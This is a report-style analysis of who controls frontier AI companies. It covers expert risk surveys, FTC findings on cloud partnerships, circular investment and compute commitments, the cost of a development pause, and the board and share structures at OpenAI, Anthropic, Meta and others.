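Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued that fear of AI could lead to excessive concentration of control. *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that he told an interviewer in August 2026 that people who dread losing control of AI may be willing to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". Wheatley took this as a reference to Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wants stronger government regulation. OpenAI would be subject to that regulation, so Altman is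 not a neutral judge of it. His concern is reasonable for some rules, such as a licence that only the largest companies could afford, but a duty to let outsiders test the most powerful models would not obviously concentrate control.

### How far rivals still check one another

As long as several developers have similarly capable models, a government that distrusts one developer can buy from another and use one company's AI to examine another's. Open-weight models are a further check because anyone can download them and run them on their own machines, so the developer cannot take them back. Wheatley reported that Chinese companies had used such models to match the best from Anthropic and OpenAI at much lower running costs, although in December 2026 the strongest public models are still American and closed.

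How much protection freely downloadable models give against concentrated control depends on how fast AI is improving. If capability doubles every year, a free model three months behind the best one is nearly as good, but if it doubles every month, the free model has an eighth of the capability. People who download a model also need chips to run it. A government or company with a thousand times as much compute can run roughly a thousand times as many copies, even if everyone has the same model.

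States are only a limited check on one another's use of AI. A country that used AI to dominate its neighbours would face other armies, some of them also equipped with AI. But foreign rivals seldom protect people from their own government, so they do little to prevent a domestic coup or its consequences. They may even help the coup's supporters, who can cite the foreign threat as a reason to give fewer people control of AI.

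Competition has opposite effects in these arguments. For Cotra, close rivals prevent one company from becoming too strong, so her argument is weaker while they stay close. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions would replace people with AI largely because of competition among companies and among states. Having ten equally strong developers would reduce the risk of a single dominant company, but people might lose control of their institutions faster.

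### What 272 experts thought

None of these outcomes has happened, so their probability can't be calculated from past cases. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues instead asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries to judge 24 kinds of risk for the period up to 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. They held three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

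Each expert rated the severity only of risks they claimed to know about. They divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), first assuming that nobody adopted new measures against AI risks and then assuming that companies and governments took practical, cost-effective ones. These are the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity, no new measures | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures (95% interval) | Chance with practical measures |
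|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The differences in average severity are tiny and the intervals overlap, so the order within this group means little. As the last column shows, experts thought that practical measures would cut the danger from competitive dynamics by more than half, but the danger from power centralisation by only about two fifths. One expert called power centralisation perhaps "the most stubbornly persistent risk", because AI developers are often best placed to capture its benefits. Another pointed out that such measures address safety rather than competition, and that antitrust cases move slowly. But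 the survey described the measures in only a sentence, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

The 18 percent covers more than the chance of an AI-enabled dictatorship. The survey defined power centralisation broadly, as a build-up of power and resources in certain groups that leads to unfairly shared benefits and more inequality. An outcome could count as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, cost at least $100 billion, or brought global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these outcomes may not be equally bad. A respondent who expected huge financial losses but no change of political system could have put many points on "catastrophic".

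The experts' comments suggest that they had different things in mind. One imagined large AI companies selling data to a government that used it for surveillance. Another described established companies driving start-ups out of the market, at a cost of up to $10 billion. A third pointed to the share of the American stock market made up by ten mostly AI-related companies, and added that it might just be a bubble.

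Experts disagreed most about the worst outcomes. Saeri and colleagues name power centralisation among the risks with more disagreement, since there are no historical frequencies on which to base estimates. The interval in the table shows the uncertainty in the experts' average, not how widely their individual estimates varied. That average comes from a fairly small group, because only 80 of the 272 claimed expertise in power centralisation.

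People who specialise in a risk may be unusually worried about it, but the whole panel was also asked to choose up to three risks that concerned them most. Of the panel, 23.5 percent chose power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 percent. If everyone had picked three of the 24 risks at random, about 12.5 percent would have chosen each one. The worry therefore extends beyond the specialists, although everyone had agreed to take a survey about AI risks, and 79 percent came from Europe or North America.

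Expert ratings can show that informed people take a danger seriously, how they rank it against others and where they disagree, but they cannot establish how often it would happen. They also cannot show which of the arguments above is right, because the survey had no questions about the separate steps. In studies of long-range forecasting, specialists have often given extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the most accurate general forecasters did.

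The panel gave most of the responsibility for addressing the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues warn that competition could weaken both groups' efforts at once, because it discourages caution and tempts developers to press for lighter rules. The experts gave comparatively little responsibility to the companies that supply compute and data, and rated them among the least vulnerable. They may have underestimated suppliers that can decide which developers get to grow, although their ratings fit the usual view that whoever designs a product should answer for it.

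## Investment, chip and cloud ties between AI companies

How much say a supplier has over an AI developer depends largely on their contracts, most of which are secret. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, has seen some of them. Its staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) covers three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic.

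The agency used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information from companies without accusing them of wrongdoing. In January 2024 it ordered all five companies to hand over their agreements, their internal reasons for the deals, and documents showing how far each influenced its partner. They supplied material until September 2024. The public version blacks out confidential details, so it often attributes a term to "at least one" partnership without naming the companies.

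### What the FTC found in three partnerships

The sums below come from press reports and company announcements that FTC staff collected.

| Partnership | Investment in the developer | Developer's promised cloud spending |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any promise tied to the last $4 billion invested |
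| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Amazon and Google reportedly held non-voting shares in Anthropic. Microsoft had a claim on OpenAI's profits, reportedly capped at $92 billion. The cloud companies also received a share of some of their partners' revenue. Some internal documents discussed the possibility of a cloud company buying its partner outright.

At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and at least one entitled the cloud company to advance notice of important decisions. The companies used these rights to varying degrees. Advance notice gives the cloud company time to object or to prepare a competing product, but not the right to block a decision.

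The clearest right that cloud partners had over developers' decisions concerned the timing of releases. At least one developer had to keep the models on its partner's cloud level with those it sold directly, so it could not release a new model itself before the partner had it, or attract customers by reserving a much better version for its own service. The published findings describe no similar right over safeguards or over a decision to pause.

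Cloud companies also learned a great deal about their partners. One saw its partner's weekly revenue figures, and another called its partner a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". In some cases they could examine their partners' models and methods, although all three were building models of their own. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation". These rights weakened OpenAI's position, because Microsoft had less to lose if the partnership broke down.

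Leaving a cloud provider takes time as well as money. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its work to Microsoft's cloud, and its published code suggests that it was still moving 17 months later. At the time of the study, developers could get Amazon's and Google's own AI chips only through those companies' clouds. A developer that relied on those chips would have had to rewrite some of its software to switch providers.

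The report also discusses how the partnerships might harm competition, for example by leaving smaller developers short of chips. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called that part speculation and advised readers to skip it or read it "with tremendous skepticism". He thought a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions, and the staff wrote that they had not analysed the effect on competition. Ferguson still voted to publish the report and praised what it revealed about the deals. The report's age is now a bigger problem than the speculation, because both developers have since signed much larger contracts.

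### Where an invested dollar goes

FTC staff used the term "circular spending" for investments that return to the investor as payment for its services. Amazon's first $4 billion investment in Anthropic is a good example, because Anthropic reportedly agreed to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years. A dollar of it could travel like this:

1. Amazon pays Anthropic the dollar and receives non-voting shares. It gains a claim on Anthropic's future value but no vote on its directors.
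2. Anthropic pays the dollar back to Amazon for computing. Amazon gains a right to payment and some influence over the speed of scaling, since it decides how much capacity to build beyond what it has promised.
3. Amazon spends part of the dollar on chips. If it buys them from Nvidia, Nvidia gains revenue and can decide which customers get scarce chips first. If Amazon uses chips that it designed itself, it keeps more of the money.
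4. Nvidia can invest its profits in AI developers, which need more computing, and the cycle starts again.

If a dollar's worth of computing costs Amazon 60 cents to supply (an invented figure), Amazon has acquired a dollar's worth of shares for 60 cents. It also takes less risk than an ordinary investor, because it still owns the data centres. One cloud company in the FTC study noted that if its partner ran out of money, it could resell the capacity or use it itself. Another had said publicly that separate teams negotiated its investments and its cloud contracts, but internal documents suggested that several of the companies saw the two as linked.

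Nvidia invests in many of its own customers. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion. Anthropic, in turn, promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud, running on Nvidia chips. IEEE Techblog's *Will Nvidia’s Retreat from Circular Financing Deals Curtail the AI CAPEX* cites PitchBook, a financial data company, which counted 296 venture investments by Nvidia since 2023. Nvidia had backed nearly a third of the AI start-ups founded since then that had reached a value of $1 billion. These counts do not show how large the stakes were or whether Nvidia used them to influence anyone. Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's chief executive has since raised doubts about whether it will keep investing at this pace.

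Circular deals can make demand look stronger than it is, because the supplier records revenue that began as its own money. But these deals cannot fund the whole build-out. Large cloud companies supplied $15 billion of the money Anthropic raised in May 2026. If Anthropic spent all of it with them, that would cover about a fifth of what it owes under its contracts, mostly for computing, in the year from October 2026. The rest has to come from customers, lenders and other investors.

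### How large the commitments had become by late 2026

Anthropic (2026) announced that its May 2026 funding round raised $65 billion and valued the company at $965 billion. Fortune (2026) put OpenAI's latest valuation, from March, at $852 billion. The investors in Anthropic's round included the memory chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix. Anthropic also announced agreements for up to five gigawatts of computing capacity from Amazon and five from Google and the chip company Broadcom. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. Another agreement gave Anthropic access to data centres owned by SpaceX, whose xAI models compete with Anthropic's Claude.

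Lenders have become part of these arrangements too. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described a plan in June 2026 to borrow about $36 billion through a separate company, which would buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom would bear part of the loss if the chips were worth less than expected. By October Broadcom was itself lending Anthropic up to $42 billion, according to IEEE Techblog. A supplier that lends to a customer wants that customer to keep growing so that it can buy more chips and repay the loan.

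Anthropic disclosed more of its finances as it prepared to sell shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports from an amended filing of November 10 that the company had $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing. Of this, it owed $70.7 billion in the 12 months from October 2026 and expected to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. If the second figure includes the first, annual obligations rise to an average of about $117 billion between the end of those 12 months and the end of 2030. Customers have made no matching commitment, and Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that they can leave at any time.

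Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have made even bigger commitments. Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion in future spending by the five companies (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*). Alphabet accounted for over $1 trillion and Meta for over $800 billion. About $1.3 trillion was for leases that had not yet begun, some lasting 30 years, and $1.9 trillion was for other orders. The companies report these figures differently, and some of the money is for things other than data centres, such as content deals at Alphabet and Amazon. Adding Anthropic's obligations to the total would count some data centres twice, because cloud companies build capacity that Anthropic has promised to rent.

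Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) describes suppliers and data-centre builders borrowing against the technology companies' promises of future payment, which lets them build before those companies have paid anything or recorded a debt. In August 2026 Murugaboopathy reported for Reuters that the five companies' leases that had not yet begun came to nearly four times the lease debts already on their books. If demand for AI disappoints, the companies may have to pay for decades for buildings they do not need. A new chief executive at any of them would inherit these contracts.

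### What a six-month pause would cost

In a hypothetical example, a developer owes $70 billion a year under take-or-pay commitments, which require it to pay for computing even if it doesn't use it. This is close to what Anthropic owes in the first year, but the other numbers are invented. Each year, the developer spends $10 billion on everything else and earns $80 billion from customers. It has $100 billion in cash when it stops all work on more capable models for six months.

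During those months it has to pay $35 billion for computing and $5 billion for everything else. If it had used half of its computing to develop new models, it pays $17.5 billion for capacity it no longer needs for that purpose. But it would have spent this money without the pause too, so its finances get worse only if revenue falls, which might happen if customers moved to rivals with newer models.

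| What happens to revenue | Revenue during the pause | Shortfall during the pause | Yearly shortfall if revenue then stays at its new level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers spend as before | $40 billion | None | None |
| Revenue falls steadily and ends 30% lower | $34 billion | $6 billion | $24 billion |
| Revenue falls steadily and ends 60% lower | $28 billion | $12 billion | $48 billion |
| The developer also withdraws its existing models | $0 | $40 billion | $80 billion |

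With $100 billion in cash, the developer gets through the pause in every case, but the aftermath could be much more expensive. If revenue stayed 60 percent lower after the pause, the remaining $88 billion would last about 22 months. A developer that started with $10 billion would need new money before the pause ended.

The developer could reduce the shortfall by renting out the spare capacity, if its contracts allow, or by using it for safety research that it would otherwise have paid for separately. It could also cancel contracts that have an exit clause. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX costs $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but InterCapital reports that either side can end it with 90 days' notice. Giving notice on the first day of a six-month pause would save about $3.75 billion.

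Few of the parties could order the developer to resume. A plain take-or-pay contract entitles a cloud provider to payment but gives it no say in how the developer uses the machines. The provider could cut off capacity or sue only if the developer missed a payment. Lenders could demand early repayment if the pause broke a condition of their loan, such as a minimum level of revenue. Shareholders with enough votes could replace the board and, through it, the chief executive. Investors without votes could refuse to join the next funding round, which would be a serious threat if the developer needed one soon.

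Anthropic could afford a short pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the filing that the company had $131 billion on hand and took in $3.9 billion more than it spent in the first half of 2026. The $131 billion is more than 1.5 times its obligations for the first year. A long pause would be harder because Anthropic owes much more in later years and can pay only if its revenue grows.

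*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that investors have bet on speed and so "will not let the companies slow down either". That claim is too strong for a six-month pause by a developer with this much cash. It fits better if the pause is longer or the developer depends on its next funding round. The size of a company's commitments is therefore a poor measure of its freedom to pause unless one also knows its cash, its exit clauses and how loyal its customers are.

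### Shared directors and shared owners

The investor Reid Hoffman sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years, until he left OpenAI's board in March 2023 to avoid potential conflicts of interest. Microsoft later had an observer on OpenAI's board, who could attend meetings but not vote. It gave up this seat in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the partnership. According to the FTC staff report, Microsoft still expected to receive information from OpenAI, so giving up the seat may have made little difference.

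In the United States, Section 8 of the Clayton Act bars competing corporations above a certain size from sharing directors or officers. It makes exceptions where they compete over very little business, for example less than 2 percent of either company's sales. The authorities do not have to show that a shared director did any harm, and the usual remedy is for that person to leave one of the boards. Section 8 does not mention board observers, and it does not cover shareholdings, loans or cloud contracts, although other parts of competition law may. Google can therefore own part of Anthropic, supply it with chips and compete with it without breaking Section 8, as long as the two companies share no directors or officers.

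Rivals can also have the same shareholders. Index funds buy shares in every company in a stock index, so the large fund managers own parts of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. In *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), Axios expected most institutional investors to "effectively index Big AI's circular economy". An investor who owns every competitor gains little when one takes customers from another, and might prefer them all to compete less.

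Economists disagree about whether common ownership affects how companies behave. In 2018 José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated that it had raised American air fares by 3 to 7 percent on the average route. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone re-examined the question in 2022 and found no such effect. They attributed the link between ownership and prices to the airlines' market shares, which are part of the usual measure of common ownership and can be related to prices for other reasons. It is also unclear how a fund manager with a few percent of an airline's shares would get it to raise fares.

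Common ownership could make frontier AI companies more cautious. Shareholders who owned all three labs in Gan's model would want the longer delay that the labs choose when they act as one. They would also lose money on every holding in a catastrophe. But the companies' spending suggests that shared owners have not restrained them much. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders' extra votes would make it hard for other shareholders to restrain the company.

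### Developers with several backers

Anthropic rents computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, and uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia. In May 2026 it announced that Claude was the first frontier model available on all three of the largest cloud platforms. OpenAI has loosened its ties to Microsoft. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right to be offered OpenAI's new computing contracts first, and in return OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

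This independence has limits. InterCapital considers Anthropic's choice of suppliers genuine but notes that the company still has a large fixed bill. Some of the suppliers are also rivals. One of them, SpaceX, can use the 90-day exit clause too, and could withdraw computing for which Anthropic pays $15 billion a year. Anthropic would then have to find other capacity quickly or slow down, so a competitor has real power over how fast Anthropic can scale.

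The companies still compete hard despite their financial ties. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell models that rival those of developers they have backed, and Anthropic's valuation overtook OpenAI's within a few months. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, cite a leaked 2023 Google memo's claim that frontier developers had "no moat", meaning nothing to stop a rival from overtaking them. They add that open-weight models, which Chinese companies now lead in developing, make the leading developers' position more fragile. The American telecoms company AT&T, for example, increased the share of its AI use that ran on open models from 20 percent in May 2026 to 40 percent in September, according to IEEE Techblog.

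This competition is good evidence that a few investors do not run the industry as a single bloc, but it does not make pausing any easier. In the hypothetical example, the cost of a pause depended almost entirely on how many customers left, and customers leave more readily when a rival offers something just as good.

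## Legal control of AI companies

A supplier can refuse a developer more compute, but only a majority of the board of directors can dismiss the chief executive. Whoever can choose most of the directors can therefore usually choose the chief executive too. The six companies below choose their directors and chief executives in very different ways.

| Company | Who elects the directors | Who can block a change of chief executive |
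|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints and removes all of them | The Foundation's board |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven; the founders control the vote for the other three | The trust's four directors, if they vote together |
| Google (Alphabet) | Shareholders; the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have just over half the votes | Page and Brin together |
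| Meta | Shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, has over 60 percent of the votes | Zuckerberg |
| Microsoft | Shareholders, with one vote per share | No single shareholder |
| Elon Musk's AI business (xAI, part of SpaceX) | Shareholders; Musk has a majority of the votes | Musk |

At Meta and SpaceX, the board could in principle dismiss the chief executive, but he could then use his votes to replace the directors. Microsoft comes closest to the manager-controlled companies that Berle and Means described, since even its largest shareholder holds less than a tenth of the stock. OpenAI and Anthropic gave bodies with a public mission the power to choose directors.

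### OpenAI's path from charity to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. It had no shareholders, so nobody could buy control of it, and its directors chose their own successors. Its backers announced pledges of $1 billion, but donations came to only about $130 million, far too little to train large models.

In 2019 OpenAI set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money but was controlled by the nonprofit's board. First-round investors could get back at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. Investors supplied most of the capital but elected no directors. In November 2023 the board used its independence to dismiss Sam Altman, who returned four days later.

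In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. OpenAI's nonprofit would have owned shares in the new corporation but lost control of the business. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, the company decided to keep the nonprofit in control. State attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf, and either could have gone to court to stop the change.

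OpenAI's recapitalisation in October 2025 replaced capped claims on its profits with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the company, Microsoft received about 27 percent, and employees and other investors received the rest. The Foundation gave up its right to all profits above the caps, a right that would have been worth more than its new stake only if OpenAI became enormously profitable.

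*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes an agreement with California's attorney general under which the OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of OpenAI. This power does not depend on the size of the Foundation's stake. Microsoft's stake was slightly larger, but it cannot appoint any directors. If OpenAI listed its shares under these rules, public investors could not elect its directors.

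### The conditions set by Delaware and California

The California agreement also covers the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can demand changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The power to halt a release is the most direct control over release timing in these companies' published rules.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, added a condition that OpenAI's directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security matters. Ordinary law on public benefit corporations is much looser. It requires directors to balance the mission against shareholders' interests, protects those who do so in good faith, and allows only shareholders to sue to enforce the duty. Jennings also required advance notice of significant changes to OpenAI's governance, which gives her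 office time to object.

In everyday practice, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still decides. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for severe risks, an internal group assesses each model and recommends safeguards. Altman or someone he designates then judges whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee has to intervene to change that decision, so its influence depends largely on how early it learns of a problem and how willing its members are to overrule him.

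The Foundation's directors have the power to remove the company's directors, but many of them sit on both boards. If the company's directors put profit first, removing them would largely be up to the same people. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, considers the final terms stronger than the earlier proposal, but said of these directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Exceptions include Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and serves only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

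### What *Musk v. OpenAI* revealed

Musk helped found OpenAI, gave it tens of millions of dollars and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued, arguing that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had taken his donations for a charity and then turned it into a business that enriched them. The case revealed private correspondence about who would control the organisation.

By 2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that they needed a for-profit company and were negotiating its terms. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. That September Ilya Sutskever, another founder, warned Musk in an email that the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most human work). In the same email, Sutskever asked Altman why the title of chief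 executive mattered so much to him.

Brockman's private notes were more awkward for OpenAI. He wrote in 2017 that if the founders said they were committed to the nonprofit and then became a benefit corporation three months later, it would have been a lie. Both sides in the lawsuit chose which documents to emphasise, and by then Musk owned a competitor. But the messages were written years earlier, and they show that the founders already thought the choice of legal structure would decide which of them was in charge.

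In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted the finding. The trial therefore did not settle whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a promise to its donors, and it left the October 2025 structure in place. The attorneys general had been far more effective than a donor at enforcing the charity's original purpose, because they could set conditions before the restructuring took effect.

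### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start. It gave the trust a special Class T share with no claim on profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, describes the trustees as having no financial interest in the company. The trustees can elect and remove a majority of its board.

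The trust has five seats, and the sitting trustees fill vacancies by majority vote. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) adds that they must first notify a committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. The founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that this could preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence, and called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

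In October 2026 the trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that the fifth seat became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become an Anthropic executive. A trustee who might later want a job at the company has a reason to avoid a fight with its management, even without owning any shares, though Cuéllar's move does not show that he was lenient as a trustee.

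The trust's majority was also weaker in practice during 2026 than on paper. The trust had filled all four of its seats when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board in April. But Jay Kreps, another of its directors, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in early October (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the charter then in force let Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, break most ties. He could not do so where he had a conflict of interest, which would presumably include a vote on his own dismissal. On other matters, his side could win a vote against every director the trust had chosen.

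Accounts differ on what the trustees can do besides choosing directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, says the trust can block important decisions. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes that, according to Anthropic's filing, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. These accounts may be compatible. According to loops, Anthropic must tell the trust in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trustees can then appeal to the directors they elected and replace them if they refuse to act.

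It is less clear who at Anthropic must approve a dangerous model's release. Frazier said he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board, so the trust may have no say until someone brings the question to the directors.

### What Anthropic's stock listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The offering raised $81.3 billion. The previous record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, was the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. Almost none of the new shareholders gained influence over who runs the company.

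| Share class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust | Elects four of seven directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
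| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote elects the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Before the listing, holders of preferred shares, the kind that large private investors had bought, elected one of those three. Those investors no longer have a reserved seat, because the founders' single Class F share decides the general vote on its own. After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent, according to Zinner, and neither could vote for directors.

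Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that a majority of the founders in the group must agree on how to vote the founders' share. That means four people while all seven remain, or two if only three do. If they cannot agree, the share's votes are split in proportion to the public's votes, so a proposal with 60 percent support among Class A shares would get 60 percent overall. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

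The founders' power is far greater than their financial stake. Each of the seven held about 240 million ordinary shares before the offering. Together they owned roughly a tenth of the company, based on a block of 847 million shares that Anthropic put into a fund for public causes, which was about 5 percent of the company. The founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their holdings, but this will not reduce the votes attached to the special share. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amodei can also vote the shares of two charities under irrevocable proxies.

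Anthropic justifies the arrangement by saying that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), which reprints a Reuters report. The arrangement protects the founders equally from shareholders who might demand faster releases and from those who think the founders are moving too fast.

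The listing also settled part of the argument over whether shareholders could override the trust. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, but did not publish the threshold. The charter that loops examined contained no such mechanism, which suggested that it was in the unpublished trust agreement. Anthropic filed that agreement with its prospectus in October 2026. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can overrule the trust by acting together, while ordinary public shareholders cannot. He expects the founders to run the company while their special share lasts, and the trust to run it once enough of them have left.

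This gives employees a formal role in a dispute between the founders and the trust. They lose their voting stock if they join a rival, so only people who stay with the company have a say. Many of them also own ordinary shares, so a trust that wanted to stop a profitable model would need some of them to accept a loss.

Anthropic's listing did give more shareholders the right to sue directors for failing to balance profit and purpose. Under Delaware law, shareholders in an unlisted public benefit corporation need 2 percent of its stock to sue on these grounds, but in a listed one, $2 million worth is enough. At the offer price of $83, that was about 24,000 Anthropic shares. An ordinary pension fund could now sue, though such a lawsuit would still be hard to win.

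### How founders keep control through dual-class shares

Anthropic's special share is a variation on the dual-class shares that give the founders of Alphabet and Meta ten votes per share. Someone who owned 100 such shares in a company with 900 ordinary ones would have 10 percent of the stock but 1,000 of the 1,900 votes, or 53 percent.

*Who Will Control AI?* (Renta, 2025), an essay for the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform, puts Zuckerberg's share of Meta's votes at over 60 percent and Page and Brin's combined share of Alphabet's votes at 90 percent. The Alphabet figure is probably too high. Page and Brin own nearly 90 percent of the ten-vote shares, but only just over half of all votes once other shareholders' ordinary shares are counted. They therefore have to vote together to decide a vote at Alphabet, while Zuckerberg can decide one at Meta alone.

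Dual-class companies have become much more common. In 2025, 41 percent of companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10 percent over the previous four and a half decades, according to figures compiled by finance professor Jay Ritter and reported by Lichtenberg. Since 1980, dual-class technology companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. This does not show that founder control improves performance, because founders whose companies are already very promising can demand better terms from investors.

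Zuckerberg's control of Meta means that shareholders could not remove him for holding back a profitable model, as they might another chief executive, so he cannot use that threat as an excuse for pressing ahead. If he keeps increasing Meta's spending on compute, he does so because he wants to, or because he fears what competitors, lenders and staff would do if he stopped. A change of mind on his part could also alter Meta's plans faster than a shareholder campaign.

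Courts can still restrain controlling shareholders who abuse their position, but several states have narrowed this protection. Renta describes how Delaware made it easier in 2025 for controlling shareholders to approve deals in which they have a personal interest, after Musk and Zuckerberg threatened to move their companies elsewhere. Texas, where Musk moved SpaceX, lets companies require shareholders to own a large amount of stock before they can sue. Founders therefore have less reason to fear a challenge in court than they did in 2023. Renta opposes these laws and stresses their dangers, while supporters argue that they prevent wasteful lawsuits.

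### Whether money wears down a company's mission

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a note in the Harvard Law Review (2025), argues that the pursuit of profit will tend to overcome structures meant to protect a company's mission. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the term "amoral drift" in 2017 for a problem that arises when someone tries to buy a company that acts on ethical concerns.

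Suppose a company refuses to sell a harmful product, and its shares are worth $100. A buyer who would sell the product offers $110. Every shareholder would give up $20 a share to prevent the harm, so all of them would reject the offer in a vote. But each decides separately whether to sell, and one person's few shares will not determine the result. Each therefore takes the extra $10, and the buyer gains control of the company.

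A nonprofit or a trust can block such a purchase because it does not have to sell. The Harvard note argues that investors can still pressure the company by withholding money it needs, and that employees who own shares can do so by threatening to leave if the board puts those shares at risk. A board may have the legal right to resist them but be left without a functioning company if it does. In this respect the argument resembles resource dependence theory, in which a legal right offers little protection against someone who controls a critical resource.

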